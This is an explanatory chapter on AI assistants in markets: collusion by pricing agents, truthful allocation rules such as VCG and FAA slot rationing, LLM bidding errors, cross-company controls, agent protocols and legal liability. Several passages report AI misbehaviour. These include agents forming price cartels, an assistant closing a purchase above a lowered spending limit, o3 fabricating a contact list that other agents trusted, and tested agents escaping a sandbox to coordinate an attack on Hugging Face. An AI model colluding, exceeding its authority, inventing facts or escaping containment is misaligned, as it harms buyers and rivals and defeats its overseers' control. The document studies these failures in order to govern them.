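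Bad intentions are also hard to detect. Fish and colleagues used prompts that would look innocent to a court, yet a small difference in wording changed the price. Asking the model whether it would collude might not warn a careful shopkeeper, since GPT-4 answered that it would not. The same researchers found that wording also affected how far agents held down their bids in auctions.

Telling assistants not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such an instruction. In *Institutional AI*, where pairs of agents chose quantities instead of prices, Lee reports that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. A seller also has little reason to add an instruction that works, because the seller would give up profit.

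Blaming the company that raised the price could punish the wrong one. In Lee's mixed markets, the firm using Gemini usually raised the price, while the firm using DeepSeek charged slightly less and made more money. Neither firm had asked its agent to lead or follow on price. A watchdog would need prices from the whole market to see this pattern.

Restricting what assistants can see is more practical, and the RealPage settlement does this for confidential data. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that hiding rivals' past prices from one seller would reduce collusion further. But petrol stations display their prices on signs so that drivers can compare them, which makes those prices available to rivals' assistants too.

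## Allocation rules that make honest reporting pay

A terminal operator writes the rules for its own dock, so it has more freedom than a regulator that finds three carriers all charging $40 and has to deal with the market as it is. If a slot goes to whoever calls a load urgent, every assistant will call every load urgent. The operator can instead look for a rule under which an assistant serves its own carrier best by telling the truth.

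*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies this problem. The designer picks an outcome, such as giving the slots to the trucks that need them most, and then chooses rules that lead self-interested parties to it. A *truthful mechanism* is an allocation rule under which no party gains by misreporting what it wants or knows.

### The revelation principle

The operator could use sealed bids, a rising price, several rounds of haggling or countless other procedures. The *revelation principle*, which Roger Myerson and other economists developed in the 1970s, narrows the search. It says that for any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a procedure that asks each party for its private information, produces the same outcome and makes honest answers an equilibrium.

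The proof is short. Suppose Alder and Birch bid for one slot, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows only that the other's value for the slot is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium each bids half its own value, so if the slot is worth $60 to Alder, Alder bids $30. The operator could instead ask each bidder for its value and bid half of that on its behalf. Alder would report $60, and its bid would still be $30. If Alder could gain by reporting $50, it could also have gained by bidding $25 in the original auction, and then $30 would not have been its equilibrium bid.

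A designer can therefore limit the search to truthful rules. If no truthful rule achieves a goal, no other procedure does either. This is how the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers every kind of bargaining.

The principle depends on demanding assumptions. The operator has to keep its word, because Alder won't report $60 if it expects the operator to charge $59 once it knows. Each party has to know its own value and be able to report everything relevant about it. The operator has to know how the parties would have bid, which depends on what they believe about each other. Even then, honesty is only one equilibrium, and the parties might settle on another or agree to lie together.

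### Charging each winner for the harm it does

The best-known truthful rule, the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, makes honesty each party's best choice whatever the others report. William Vickrey published a version for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended it in the early 1970s. Each party reports what the possible outcomes are worth to it. The operator picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, then uses the reports to calculate the loss each party's presence causes the others and charges the party that amount.

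Suppose the terminal has two equally good slots and three carriers want one each.

| Carrier | Value of a slot | Value the others get | Value the others would get without this carrier | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $300 | $220 | $320 | $100 |
| Birch | $220 | $300 | $400 | $100 |
| Cedar | $100 | $520 | $520 | $0 |

Alder and Birch win. If either had stayed away, Cedar would have had a slot worth $100 to it, so each winner pays $100. Alder gains $200 and Birch gains $120.

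Alder can't lower its payment by reporting less than $300, because the $100 comes from Cedar's report. Any report above $100 wins the slot at the same price, and a report below that loses it. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If the slot were worth only $80 to Alder, it could still win by reporting $150, but it would pay $100 and lose $20. If winners paid their own bids, Alder would want to bid just over $100, and would have to guess Cedar's figure to do it.

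The same argument works for any number of slots and carriers. Let *V* be the value the others get from the chosen allocation, and *W* the most they could have had without Alder. Alder pays *W* − *V*, so its gain is its own value plus *V*, minus *W*. Alder's report cannot change *W*. Alder therefore wants the operator to choose the allocation that maximises Alder's true value plus *V*, and the operator does that if Alder reports honestly.

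The rule also resolves the prisoner's dilemma over spare slots, in which Alder and Birch had two trucks each and the dock had four slots. A third slot would cost Alder an extra $100, the amount Birch would lose. Alder would not pay that for a spare worth $30, but would if it had a load of fish that made the spare worth $120. The operator doesn't have to know in advance how much the spare is worth to Alder that morning.

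### How the rule fails

Alder and Birch pay $100 each only because Cedar also wants a slot. If they split a $50 payment to Cedar to stay away, they get both slots for free and save $75 each. Cedar makes $50, and the operator loses $200. No carrier can gain by lying alone, but the three can gain by colluding, and their assistants might arrange this as quickly as the agents in Anthropic's pricing game formed a cartel.

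False identities are a problem when slots are worth more together. Suppose Alder has two trucks, each carrying half of one machine, so one slot is useless to it but the pair is worth $300. Birch also needs both slots, and the pair is worth $220 to it. If both report honestly, Alder wins and pays $220. But Birch could register two subsidiaries and have each claim that a single slot is worth $220. Their combined bids of $440 would beat Alder's $300. Each subsidiary would pay only $80, the difference between the $300 Alder would have gained and the $220 the other subsidiary supposedly gains. Birch would then get both slots for $160, even though they are worth more to Alder.

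The payments also leave the operator with $200 that the carriers may want back. If it refunds the money in equal shares, each carrier gets about $67. Cedar can then gain by reporting $150 instead of $100, which raises both payments to $150 and its refund to $100. Honest reporting requires that no carrier's refund depend on its own report, and such refunds don't generally add up to the amount collected. When the carriers already own the slots and trade them, the payments may instead fall short, and an outside party has to cover the difference.

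### Why airlines kept quiet about delays

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines improved the reporting of delays without using money. When bad weather reduces the number of planes an airport can land, the FAA starts a *ground delay programme*, which holds planes at their departure airports so that they don't have to circle at their destination. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) gives the example of an airport that normally lands 60 flights an hour but can now land only 30, so the FAA has to decide who gets the 30 slots.

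Its old procedure, Grover–Jack, ranked flights by the times airlines reported. Suppose the weather delays every flight by an hour, so a flight due at noon should land at one. If the airline reports that the plane needs 30 minutes of repairs, the procedure treats it as a 12:30 flight and lands it at 1:30, even though mechanics could have finished the repairs during the weather delay. People in the industry called this the "double penalty".

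The airlines responded by withholding the news. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012) explains that an airline could sometimes fill a slot it could no longer use with another of its flights, but otherwise the slot went to waste. Airlines had the same worry about cancellations, because reporting one early could mean losing the slot and getting nothing for it. In a 1996 memo that Schummer and Vohra quote, the US Department of Transportation asked how to detect an airline that "sits on a slot that it is not planning to use".

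### Ration-by-schedule and compression

In January 1998 the FAA began testing a new system at San Francisco and Newark. Its first step, *ration-by-schedule*, orders flights by their original scheduled arrival times and gives each one the earliest slot left. An airline can't lose its place by reporting a delay, because nothing it reports affects the order.

The next step, *compression*, fills the gaps that cancellations and delays leave. Ball, Vossen and Hoffman's *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making*, a set of slides from the early 2000s, uses an example with eight flights and a slot every two minutes, in which American Airlines cancels one flight and frees the 12:02 slot.

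| Flight | Earliest arrival | Slot after ration-by-schedule | Slot after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| American 2 (cancelled) | 12:01 | 12:02 | – |
| United 1 | 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:02 |
| US Airways 1 | 12:03 | 12:06 | 12:04 |
| United 2 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 12:06 |
| Continental 1 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| US Airways 2 | 12:06 | 12:12 | 12:12 |
| American 3 | 12:07 | 12:14 | 12:08 |

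The system first offers the 12:02 slot to American's own later flight, American 3, but that flight can't arrive before 12:07. United 1 can use the slot, so it moves up and American receives United's 12:04 slot in exchange. The 12:04 slot is still too early for American 3, so US Airways 1 takes it and American receives the 12:06 slot. United 2 takes that one, and American receives the 12:08 slot, which American 3 can use.

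These moves save 12 minutes of delay in total. Moving every later flight up by one slot would also save 12 minutes, but American would get only two of them. Compression gives it six, which is a good reason to report the cancellation. Without the report, American 3 would still land at 12:14.

### What the new system achieved

Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*, measured the effects over the first 18 months. The FAA ran compression 1,385 times at 21 airports, reducing planned delay by an average of 12.7% and a total of about 3.17 million minutes. Airlines could already have achieved roughly half of this by rearranging their own flights. The other half, worth about $40 million at $25 a minute, required exchanges between airlines. These figures cover planned delay on the ground, and longer waits in the air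 may have offset some of the savings.

The FAA also learned about cancellations earlier. At one of the two trial airports, its older sources would have revealed a cancellation an average of 29 minutes after the scheduled departure. With the airlines' new messages, it knew 48 minutes before departure. Better incentives explain only part of this improvement, because the new system also let airlines report a cancellation directly by electronic message. Previously they had to telephone or substitute another flight. Predictions of departure times also improved, but they began improving before the trials, when airlines had already started sending data.

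The delays were still unfair even with honest reports. The FAA exempts flights that are already in the air or that come from distant airports, so the remaining flights absorb more of the delay. Ball, Vossen and Hoffman found that in early 2001 these exemptions added about 11 minutes of delay per US Airways flight at Boston. When they counted the exempt flights' slots against each airline's share, the added delay fell to two minutes.

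Schummer and Vohra proved that compression gives airlines no reason to misreport when a flight can arrive. But they found cases in which an airline gains by keeping a slot it can't use, for example by pretending that a cancelled flight is still coming. Schummer told Kellogg Insight that an airline would have to run the computations to find such a case, and that the FAA would eventually notice that the plane had never taken off. An AI assistant could run the computations in seconds, so the FAA would have to rely more on detecting flights that never took off.

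Schummer and Abizada (2017), in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, designed rules that reward prompt cancellation more reliably. Under these rules, every remaining flight gets a slot at least as good as it would have had without the cancellation. Schummer and Abizada also proved that no rule can always produce a *Pareto-efficient* allocation (one where no alternative would help one airline without hurting another), leave every airline at least as well off as it started, and remove the incentive to misreport delay costs. The same conflict arises with incentives to report delays and to give up slots promptly.

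This partly justifies the FAA's decision not to ask airlines what a delay costs them. Under ration-by-schedule, a full plane whose passengers have connections to catch has no priority over a half-empty one, unless the same airline owns both and swaps their slots. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) proposes that airlines bid for slots with credits instead of money. It simulates a day at San Francisco with 591 arrivals by 52 airlines and concludes that such a market improves on current practice. However, the simulation counts only passengers' refunds as the cost of a cancellation, and omits the cost of rebooking those passengers and getting crews and planes back into position.

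### Slot swapping in Europe

Europe's system is similar. It gives slots to delayed flights on a first-planned, first-served basis, according to *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (2025). An airline can then ask to swap the slots of two of its own flights, for example so that a plane with many connecting passengers goes first. The European air traffic research partnership, SESAR Joint Undertaking, estimates in *Air traffic flow management slot swapping* (2014) that 100 to 200 swaps take place each day. In May 2017 Eurocontrol, which manages the network, released an improved swapping tool for all airlines in Europe (Aviation Today, 2017).

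Swaps within one airline don't need a truthful mechanism. The airline bears the cost of delaying one flight and gets the benefit of advancing the other, so it has no reason to mislead anyone and doesn't have to reveal its costs.

Swaps between airlines have made less progress. Europe's ATM Master Plan includes a first phase for airlines in the same alliance, but lists full deployment as "not currently planned". More recent research has focused on giving each airline more say over its own flights. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Giving airspace users a say in arrivals planning* describes a system in which an airline can recommend a priority order for all its flights affected by an arrival restriction, instead of swapping them in pairs. The Joint Undertaking has also developed a single entry point for these requests.

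### What changes when an assistant does the reporting

Schummer and Abizada point out that airlines may find it impractical to calculate and report their costs for every possible schedule. Twenty dock slots can form more than a million combinations, too many for a dispatcher to price individually. An assistant with access to delivery contracts and drivers' hours could calculate a price for any combination the operator asked about. The operator could then use rules that require more prices than people could work out themselves.

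But a truthful rule only makes it worthwhile to report a value honestly, and the assistant may have the value wrong. The agents in *Project Swap*, for example, often misjudged which books people preferred. If Birch's assistant estimates that a slot is worth $90 when it is worth $220, it will report $90. Cedar will get the slot, and the terminal will lose $120 in value.

An assistant that knows the right value may also bid badly. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this with the *second-price auction*, the single-item version of VCG, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Three agents received random values between $0 and $49. The best strategy was to bid that value, but four older models bid too little, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Their most common plan was to bid just under the value to keep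 a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) also reports that most models that depart from the best strategy in this auction bid too low, whereas people bid too high.

Zhu and colleagues got better results from an *ascending clock*, in which the price rises in steps and an agent decides at each one whether to stay in. An agent should leave when the price reaches what the item is worth to it, which is easier to work out than the best sealed bid. Average underbidding fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. In sealed-bid auctions, explaining to agents that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Telling agents to think about their opponents made them bid worse.

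Newer models bid accurately even without this help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the right bid by an average of three cents. But when the researchers reworded the rule, describing the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often calculated the best bid for an auction in which winners pay their own bids, which is two-thirds of the value when there are three bidders. The two GPT-5 models did not make this mistake. An operator could therefore change who gets the slots just by rewording its auction rules.

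Alder can avoid this risk by leaving the language model out of the last step. Under a truthful rule, the best bid is the bidder's true value, so an ordinary program can submit the figure that Alder's dispatcher has approved.

### Matching by rankings

Some allocation rules use rankings instead of prices. In *deferred acceptance*, for example, each job applicant applies to their favourite company. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices. This continues until the rejections stop. Applicants can safely rank companies in their true order of preference, because a rejection by one company doesn't harm their chances at the next.

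Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared such rules with free negotiation among agents for five applicants and five companies. They called a result *stable* if no applicant and company would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Deferred acceptance led to a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents met in random pairs and negotiated for up to 30 rounds, they reached a stable result in at most 60% of trials in every setting. Negotiation worked better when the applicants' agents could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings the result was nearly always stable, but it was much less dependable than deferred acceptance.

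The agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance. In two settings taken from an earlier experiment with human subjects, they reported their true rankings 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for the people, even though every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes a useful lie easier to find. Under the *Boston mechanism*, where an early acceptance is final and a well-chosen lie can help, the agents often lied and frequently benefited.

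As with the reworded auction, the models did not always report honestly, even when the rule provably gave them no reason to lie. Under *top trading cycles*, applicants in effect exchange their priorities at different companies, and they also have no reason to lie. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reported honestly only about 70–90% of the time in most settings. GPT-5.2 generally did better, even with its reasoning switched off, but it was less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described school admissions under the same rules.

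### One mediator or several advocates

At the airports, each airline looks after its own interests, and the FAA applies a rule to what the airlines report. Fearing and Barnhart describe the FAA as a mediator that leaves as many decisions as possible to the airlines. A more ambitious mediator would be a single AI system that replaced the separate representatives, talked to every carrier, learned what each one needed and decided who unloads when.

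A single coordinator has done better than separate assistants in simulations of shared budgets and calendars, but the users there had no reason to deceive it, and rival carriers do. Unless the mediator uses a truthful rule, every carrier will say its load is urgent, and the slots may go to the most persuasive. With a truthful rule, separate assistants can report the same facts, so the mediator loses much of its advantage. The rule also makes having the best assistant less important. A stronger model can haggle for a better price, but under VCG a carrier only needs to know its own value and report it.

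Either arrangement may expose private information. A VCG operator learns that a slot is worth $300 to Alder, and could use this when setting Alder's next annual fee. An ascending clock reveals less. With two slots and three carriers, the price stops rising when Cedar leaves at $100, so the operator never learns how much more Alder and Birch would have paid. Cryptography can hide the bids altogether. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009), Peter Bogetoft and colleagues describe a 2008 auction in which Danish farmers traded sugar-beet contracts. Three organisations computed the price together without any of them seeing an individual bid. The secrecy mattered because one of the three was Danisco, the country's only sugar-beet processor, which could have used the farmers' bids against them in later negotiations.

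A mediator can also cheat. Once the terminal operator has read the sealed reports, it could invent a fourth carrier with a value of $219. Alder and Birch would still win their slots, but each would pay $219 instead of $100, and neither could tell. Ration-by-schedule makes such cheating much harder, because an airline can compare its slots with the original timetable. The FAA also has no flights of its own in the queue, while a terminal operator collects the fees. Carriers therefore have good reason to want an independent body to run the auction, or at least to inspect its records.

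A language model would be harder to check than a timetable. Its decision might depend on how a carrier phrased its request, and might change if someone ran the same case again. If it misjudged what a delay would cost Alder, there would be no separate assistant to object on Alder's behalf.

Rival carriers therefore seem better off with separate assistants and a mediator that has a narrow job. The mediator should collect only the private information the allocation rule needs, apply the rule as published and keep a record that an independent auditor can check. The carriers would sometimes miss a better schedule that a fully informed coordinator could find. Colleagues who share a calendar have less to hide from one another, so a single coordinator is usually better for them.

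## What the operator can enforce, and who answers for failures

An allocation rule can make honesty advantageous, but it cannot correct an assistant that follows outdated instructions or misreads a word. Such failures are easy to miss because each organisation governs, and usually sees, only its own assistant. When the yoghurt did not reach its van in time, Alder's log showed that the truck had arrived on time, and the shipper's log showed a confirmed request. To find the fault, someone had to compare both logs and know what each company meant by "deadline".

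The operator can do more about this than any single carrier, because it can make common rules a condition of using the dock. Reid and colleagues describe a range of controls for such a shared environment. They say these could work in principle, and leave each organisation to decide which are worth the cost.

### A purchase above the limit

In one example, a company authorises its assistant to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During several days of talks with a seller's assistant, a manager at the buying company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's permission system. The buying assistant checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

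Suppose the price is $16,000. The table shows what each of the main controls would have done.

| Control | Effect on the purchase |
|---|---|
| Verified identity | Doesn't stop it, but shows which company's assistant agreed |
| Permission check at the moment of commitment | Blocks it, because the limit is now $10,000 |
| Agreed vocabulary | None, because both sides understood the terms |
| Joined and signed logs | Don't stop it, but show that the limit fell before the deal closed |
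| Cooling-off period | Lets the manager cancel, if someone notices in time |
| Monitoring of all assistants | Probably none, because the sale looks normal |
| Joint testing | Reveals the fault in advance, if a test changes the limit during a negotiation |

### Checking permission when the deal closes

The buyer's purchasing software should check permissions, because the assistant may not know that anything has changed. The software should also check the limit and commit the money in a single step. Otherwise, the manager could cut the limit after the software checks it but before it commits the money.

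Similar checks limit what assistants can obtain from one another. Suppose Alder's payroll assistant is allowed to approve overtime but its booking assistant is not. If the payroll assistant treats every request from another assistant as authorized, the booking assistant can get overtime approved just by asking. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that assistants pass on only the authority a task requires and check every sensitive action against the principal's current permissions, whoever requests it.

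The seller cannot look inside the buyer's permission system, so the buyer's software could send the seller a signed permit that expires after ten minutes. The permit should confirm only that the buyer accepts this price for these goods. If it also stated the buyer's spending limit, the seller's assistant could demand exactly that amount. Reid and colleagues suggest similar cryptographic proofs, such as one showing that a buyer has sufficient funds without revealing its balance.

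In experiments with the simulated group bookings described earlier, a software check before checkout worked better than written rules. This gives some support to checks at this point, but those users were sharing a meal or a trip, not competing. A permission check can also stop purchases if the permission system fails, or make the company miss good deals if someone sets a limit too low.

### Knowing who is on the other side

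A permit is useful only if the seller knows who issued it. Verified identity links each assistant to a named company, so a carrier can less easily escape a bad record by returning under a new name. The operator has to check each company at registration, trace subsidiaries to their owners and cancel stolen credentials quickly. Each assistant also needs its own credentials, because a shared account doesn't show which one acted.

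Without such checks, an operator can infer little about how many people are behind the assistants from the number of assistants. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Some payment companies already run schemes to identify AI agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an AI agent made a purchase. The launch shows that agent identification can work in real commerce, but Reid and colleagues give no figures on whether it reduces mistakes or fraud.

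Outside such schemes, no widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents. Let's Encrypt helped solve a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. An identity is also hard to cancel when no central provider can notify everyone who relies on it. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this suits a short task better than an assistant that runs for months.

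### Shared words and joined records

Agreed definitions might have saved the yoghurt, though verified identity would not have. The terminal's terms could define "deadline" as the time by which goods must be off the truck. The companies would have to negotiate such definitions and keep them up to date, and the operator could not easily tell whether each company's software followed them.

Reid and colleagues also suggest that each assistant send a structured summary of the terms before either commits. This works only if the summaries are specific. If both assistants send "deadline: 9:00", they will seem to agree, whereas "unloaded by 9:00" would have exposed the mistake.

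When a deal still goes wrong, investigators need the records from both sides. Each company can sign its own log entries with a cryptographic key, and the operator can match them by transaction number. Each entry can also include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so the carriers should keep copies of recent hashes. Joined logs also reveal customers and routes, so there is good reason to open them only for an audit or a dispute.

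A signature proves who made an entry, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true. In AI Village, a long-running experiment with AI agents, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. A signed log would have shown that Sonnet created the file, but to avoid the mistake, the agents also needed to know that Sonnet had no source for it.

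### Time to cancel

A *cooling-off period* gives people time to catch a mistake that the software missed, but a free right to cancel is valuable even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the buyer can cancel the $16,000 purchase within a day, and by then the price elsewhere is equally likely to have risen or fallen by $1,000. The buyer's assistant will cancel if the price falls and buy from someone else. On average, this gains the buyer $500 and costs the seller the same.

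A cancellation fee of slightly more than $1,000 would remove the incentive, and a manager who had never meant to spend $16,000 might still pay the fee. Free cancellation would also encourage overbooking at the dock.

A company can require a person's approval before actions that cannot wait a day or are hard to reverse, such as unloading a truck. Reid and colleagues warn that people who review too many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest adding deliberately bad requests to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

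### Watching and testing the whole group

Some failures don't appear in any single company's log. If 100 shops switch wholesalers on the same morning, each log shows a reasonable order. An operator that monitors all the assistants together can notice the rush and slow it down, much as a stock exchange can pause trading. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the threshold for stepping in secret so that assistants cannot stay just below it. But secrecy makes it harder for carriers to check that the operator treats everyone alike.

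Companies may be reluctant to hand over the data that monitoring requires. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial did not cover conflicts between AI assistants, but it shows that competitors can share warnings without sharing customer records.

Joint testing might find a problem earlier than monitoring, which finds it only once it has started. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, even inside one organisation, and recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. When several organisations are involved, each has to add its assistant to a shared copy of the system for testing.

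Rare failures take many runs to find. If assistants jam the dock on 1% of mornings, a test of 100 independent mornings has a 37% chance of missing the problem. Testing about 300 mornings reduces that chance to 5%. The results also go out of date when a company changes its model or instructions. Reid and colleagues want the participants to share the results, but sharing them could show Birch how quickly Alder's assistant gives way in a negotiation.

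Shared test environments are still at an early stage. Reid and colleagues cite Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as part of the work to develop them. A company without access to a shared environment can build stand-ins for its competitors' assistants, but the test is only as good as the company's guesses about how those assistants behave.

Any test environment also has to keep the assistants from escaping. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack.

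### What the agent protocols enforce

Common protocols provide some of these controls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in 2024, connects assistants to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, lets assistants find each other, exchange messages and delegate tasks.

Version 1.0 of A2A requires a check of the caller's permission on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). An assistant can publish a card describing what it does, but *AgentRFC* (2026) notes that signing the card is optional. Authorisation is optional in MCP, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out. The Model Context Protocol blog lists stronger authorisation among the changes in the July 2026 version.

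None of this would have prevented the $16,000 purchase. A2A can confirm that the buyer's assistant may send the seller an order, but not that the manager still allows the assistant to spend that much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that neither protocol passes on the limits on an assistant's authority when that assistant delegates work to another. The companies or the operator must add a way to do this.

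*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols against six requirements for group decisions. MCP and A2A each scored one point out of 12. Neither requires a log that reveals tampering, and none of the five protocols has rules for when to refer a decision to a person. The two scores are low partly because MCP and A2A lack voting and records of minority opinions, which matter more to a committee of agents than to rival carriers. Companies could add the missing features to A2A as extensions, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed any by June 2026.

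### When the operator has a stake

Many of these controls give the operator more power. It decides who may register, sees everyone's requests and keeps the central log. If it also runs trucks, it can give them the best slots, charge rivals more and find out which customers Alder serves. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants and leave market failures outside their study, so their controls don't fully address this conflict of interest.

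*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, involved an operator with several roles. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine stopped that program from working properly, leaving few normal offers on the exchange. Quoine's software then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether from another trader, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed trades final. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them.

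Carriers can protect themselves by insisting on written limits to the operator's powers, including when it may cancel a deal. They should also keep a signed receipt for every request, because a request the operator never entered won't appear in the log.

An independent auditor could test the ranking by submitting pairs of identical requests, one from the operator's own trucking business and one from a rival. Suppose the operator's request gets the better slot in 120 of 200 pairs. A fair system would favour the operator at least that often in only about three audits out of 1,000. The auditor would have to disguise the requests, or the operator could treat rivals fairly only during the test.

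Competition law can also help. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) prohibits the largest online platforms from unfairly ranking their own products above competitors' and from using business customers' nonpublic data to compete with them. A freight terminal is far too small for that law to apply, so its carriers would have to rely on ordinary competition law and their contracts.

### Who pays for a bad deal

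If the marketplace's rules do not settle who pays for the $16,000 purchase, the parties have to turn to general contract law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person has seen the terms, so the buyer cannot get out of the purchase on that ground alone.

The buyer could argue that its assistant no longer had authority to spend so much. Under the rule of *apparent authority*, though, a company has to honour a deal if its own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe that its representative could make it. Software is not a legal agent in the way an employee can be, but a court might apply similar reasoning. A private change to the spending limit would not affect what the seller had reason to believe, so the buyer would probably have to pay.

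The result could differ if the marketplace required a new permit for every purchase and the seller went ahead without one. The operator's rules can therefore affect who bears a loss, even when they don't prevent it.

Alder and the shipper might have no agreement about waiting charges if each reasonably understood "authorised" differently. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the parties to a cotton sale had agreed that the cotton would arrive on a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships had that name and each party meant a different one. The English court did not hold the buyer to the sale. An agreed definition of "authorised" would make it much harder to argue that Alder and the shipper had no agreement.

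Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade. In *Quoine*, the court asked what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, and did not find that the programmer had set the price to exploit a mistake. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chooses its individual offers. A court might instead look at the assistant's instructions, or at what its principal knew about its past behaviour.

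A company that loses money could try to recover it from the assistant's vendor, but the vendor's terms may cap the amount. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to negotiate contract terms with agent suppliers on security, logs, notice of incidents and liability.

### Arbitration and the terms of a deal

Disputes over small sums often cost too much to take to court. The terminal's terms can instead name an arbitrator and specify the evidence each side must provide. The operator should not choose the arbitrator for complaints about its own ranking.

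An arbitrator also has to know which terms applied. In *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, describes the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for attaching legal terms to a purchase. A company publishes its terms at a known location, the assistants check them, and the system records a hash of the terms with the payment. If the seller later produces a different version, its hash won't match the recorded one.

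In the purchase example, the protocol would prove what the two assistants agreed to, but not whether the manager had allowed the purchase. It also doesn't correct a model's mistakes. The association developed the protocol with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. Both could gain business if companies adopt it, although McCormack describes it as a noncommercial project that anyone can use.

### What pending laws would change

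The AI AGENT Act would give US consumers the right to have an AI agent use large online platforms for them. The bill, previously a discussion draft, was introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

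Besides imposing the duty of loyalty discussed earlier, the bill would require platforms to give outside agents access equivalent to what their own agents get, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Platforms would have to report refusals to the Federal Trade Commission, which could review them. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the June draft allowed a platform to block an agent only if the agent was unregistered or repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent.

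These rules would address some of an operator's conflicts of interest, but only on large consumer platforms. The bill also leaves open when an assistant can legally bind its user and who pays if the assistant acts without authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but a company whose only loss was overpaying for servers would have no claim.

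A United Nations model law on automated contracting (2024), which countries may adopt, addresses bad deals more directly. Under an optional clause, a seller could not rely on an order that the buyer had no reason to expect from its own system, if the seller knew or should have known this. The clause might protect a buyer whose assistant agreed to pay $160,000 for $16,000 worth of servers. It probably wouldn't help the buyer with the outdated limit, because $16,000 looked like an ordinary price to the seller.
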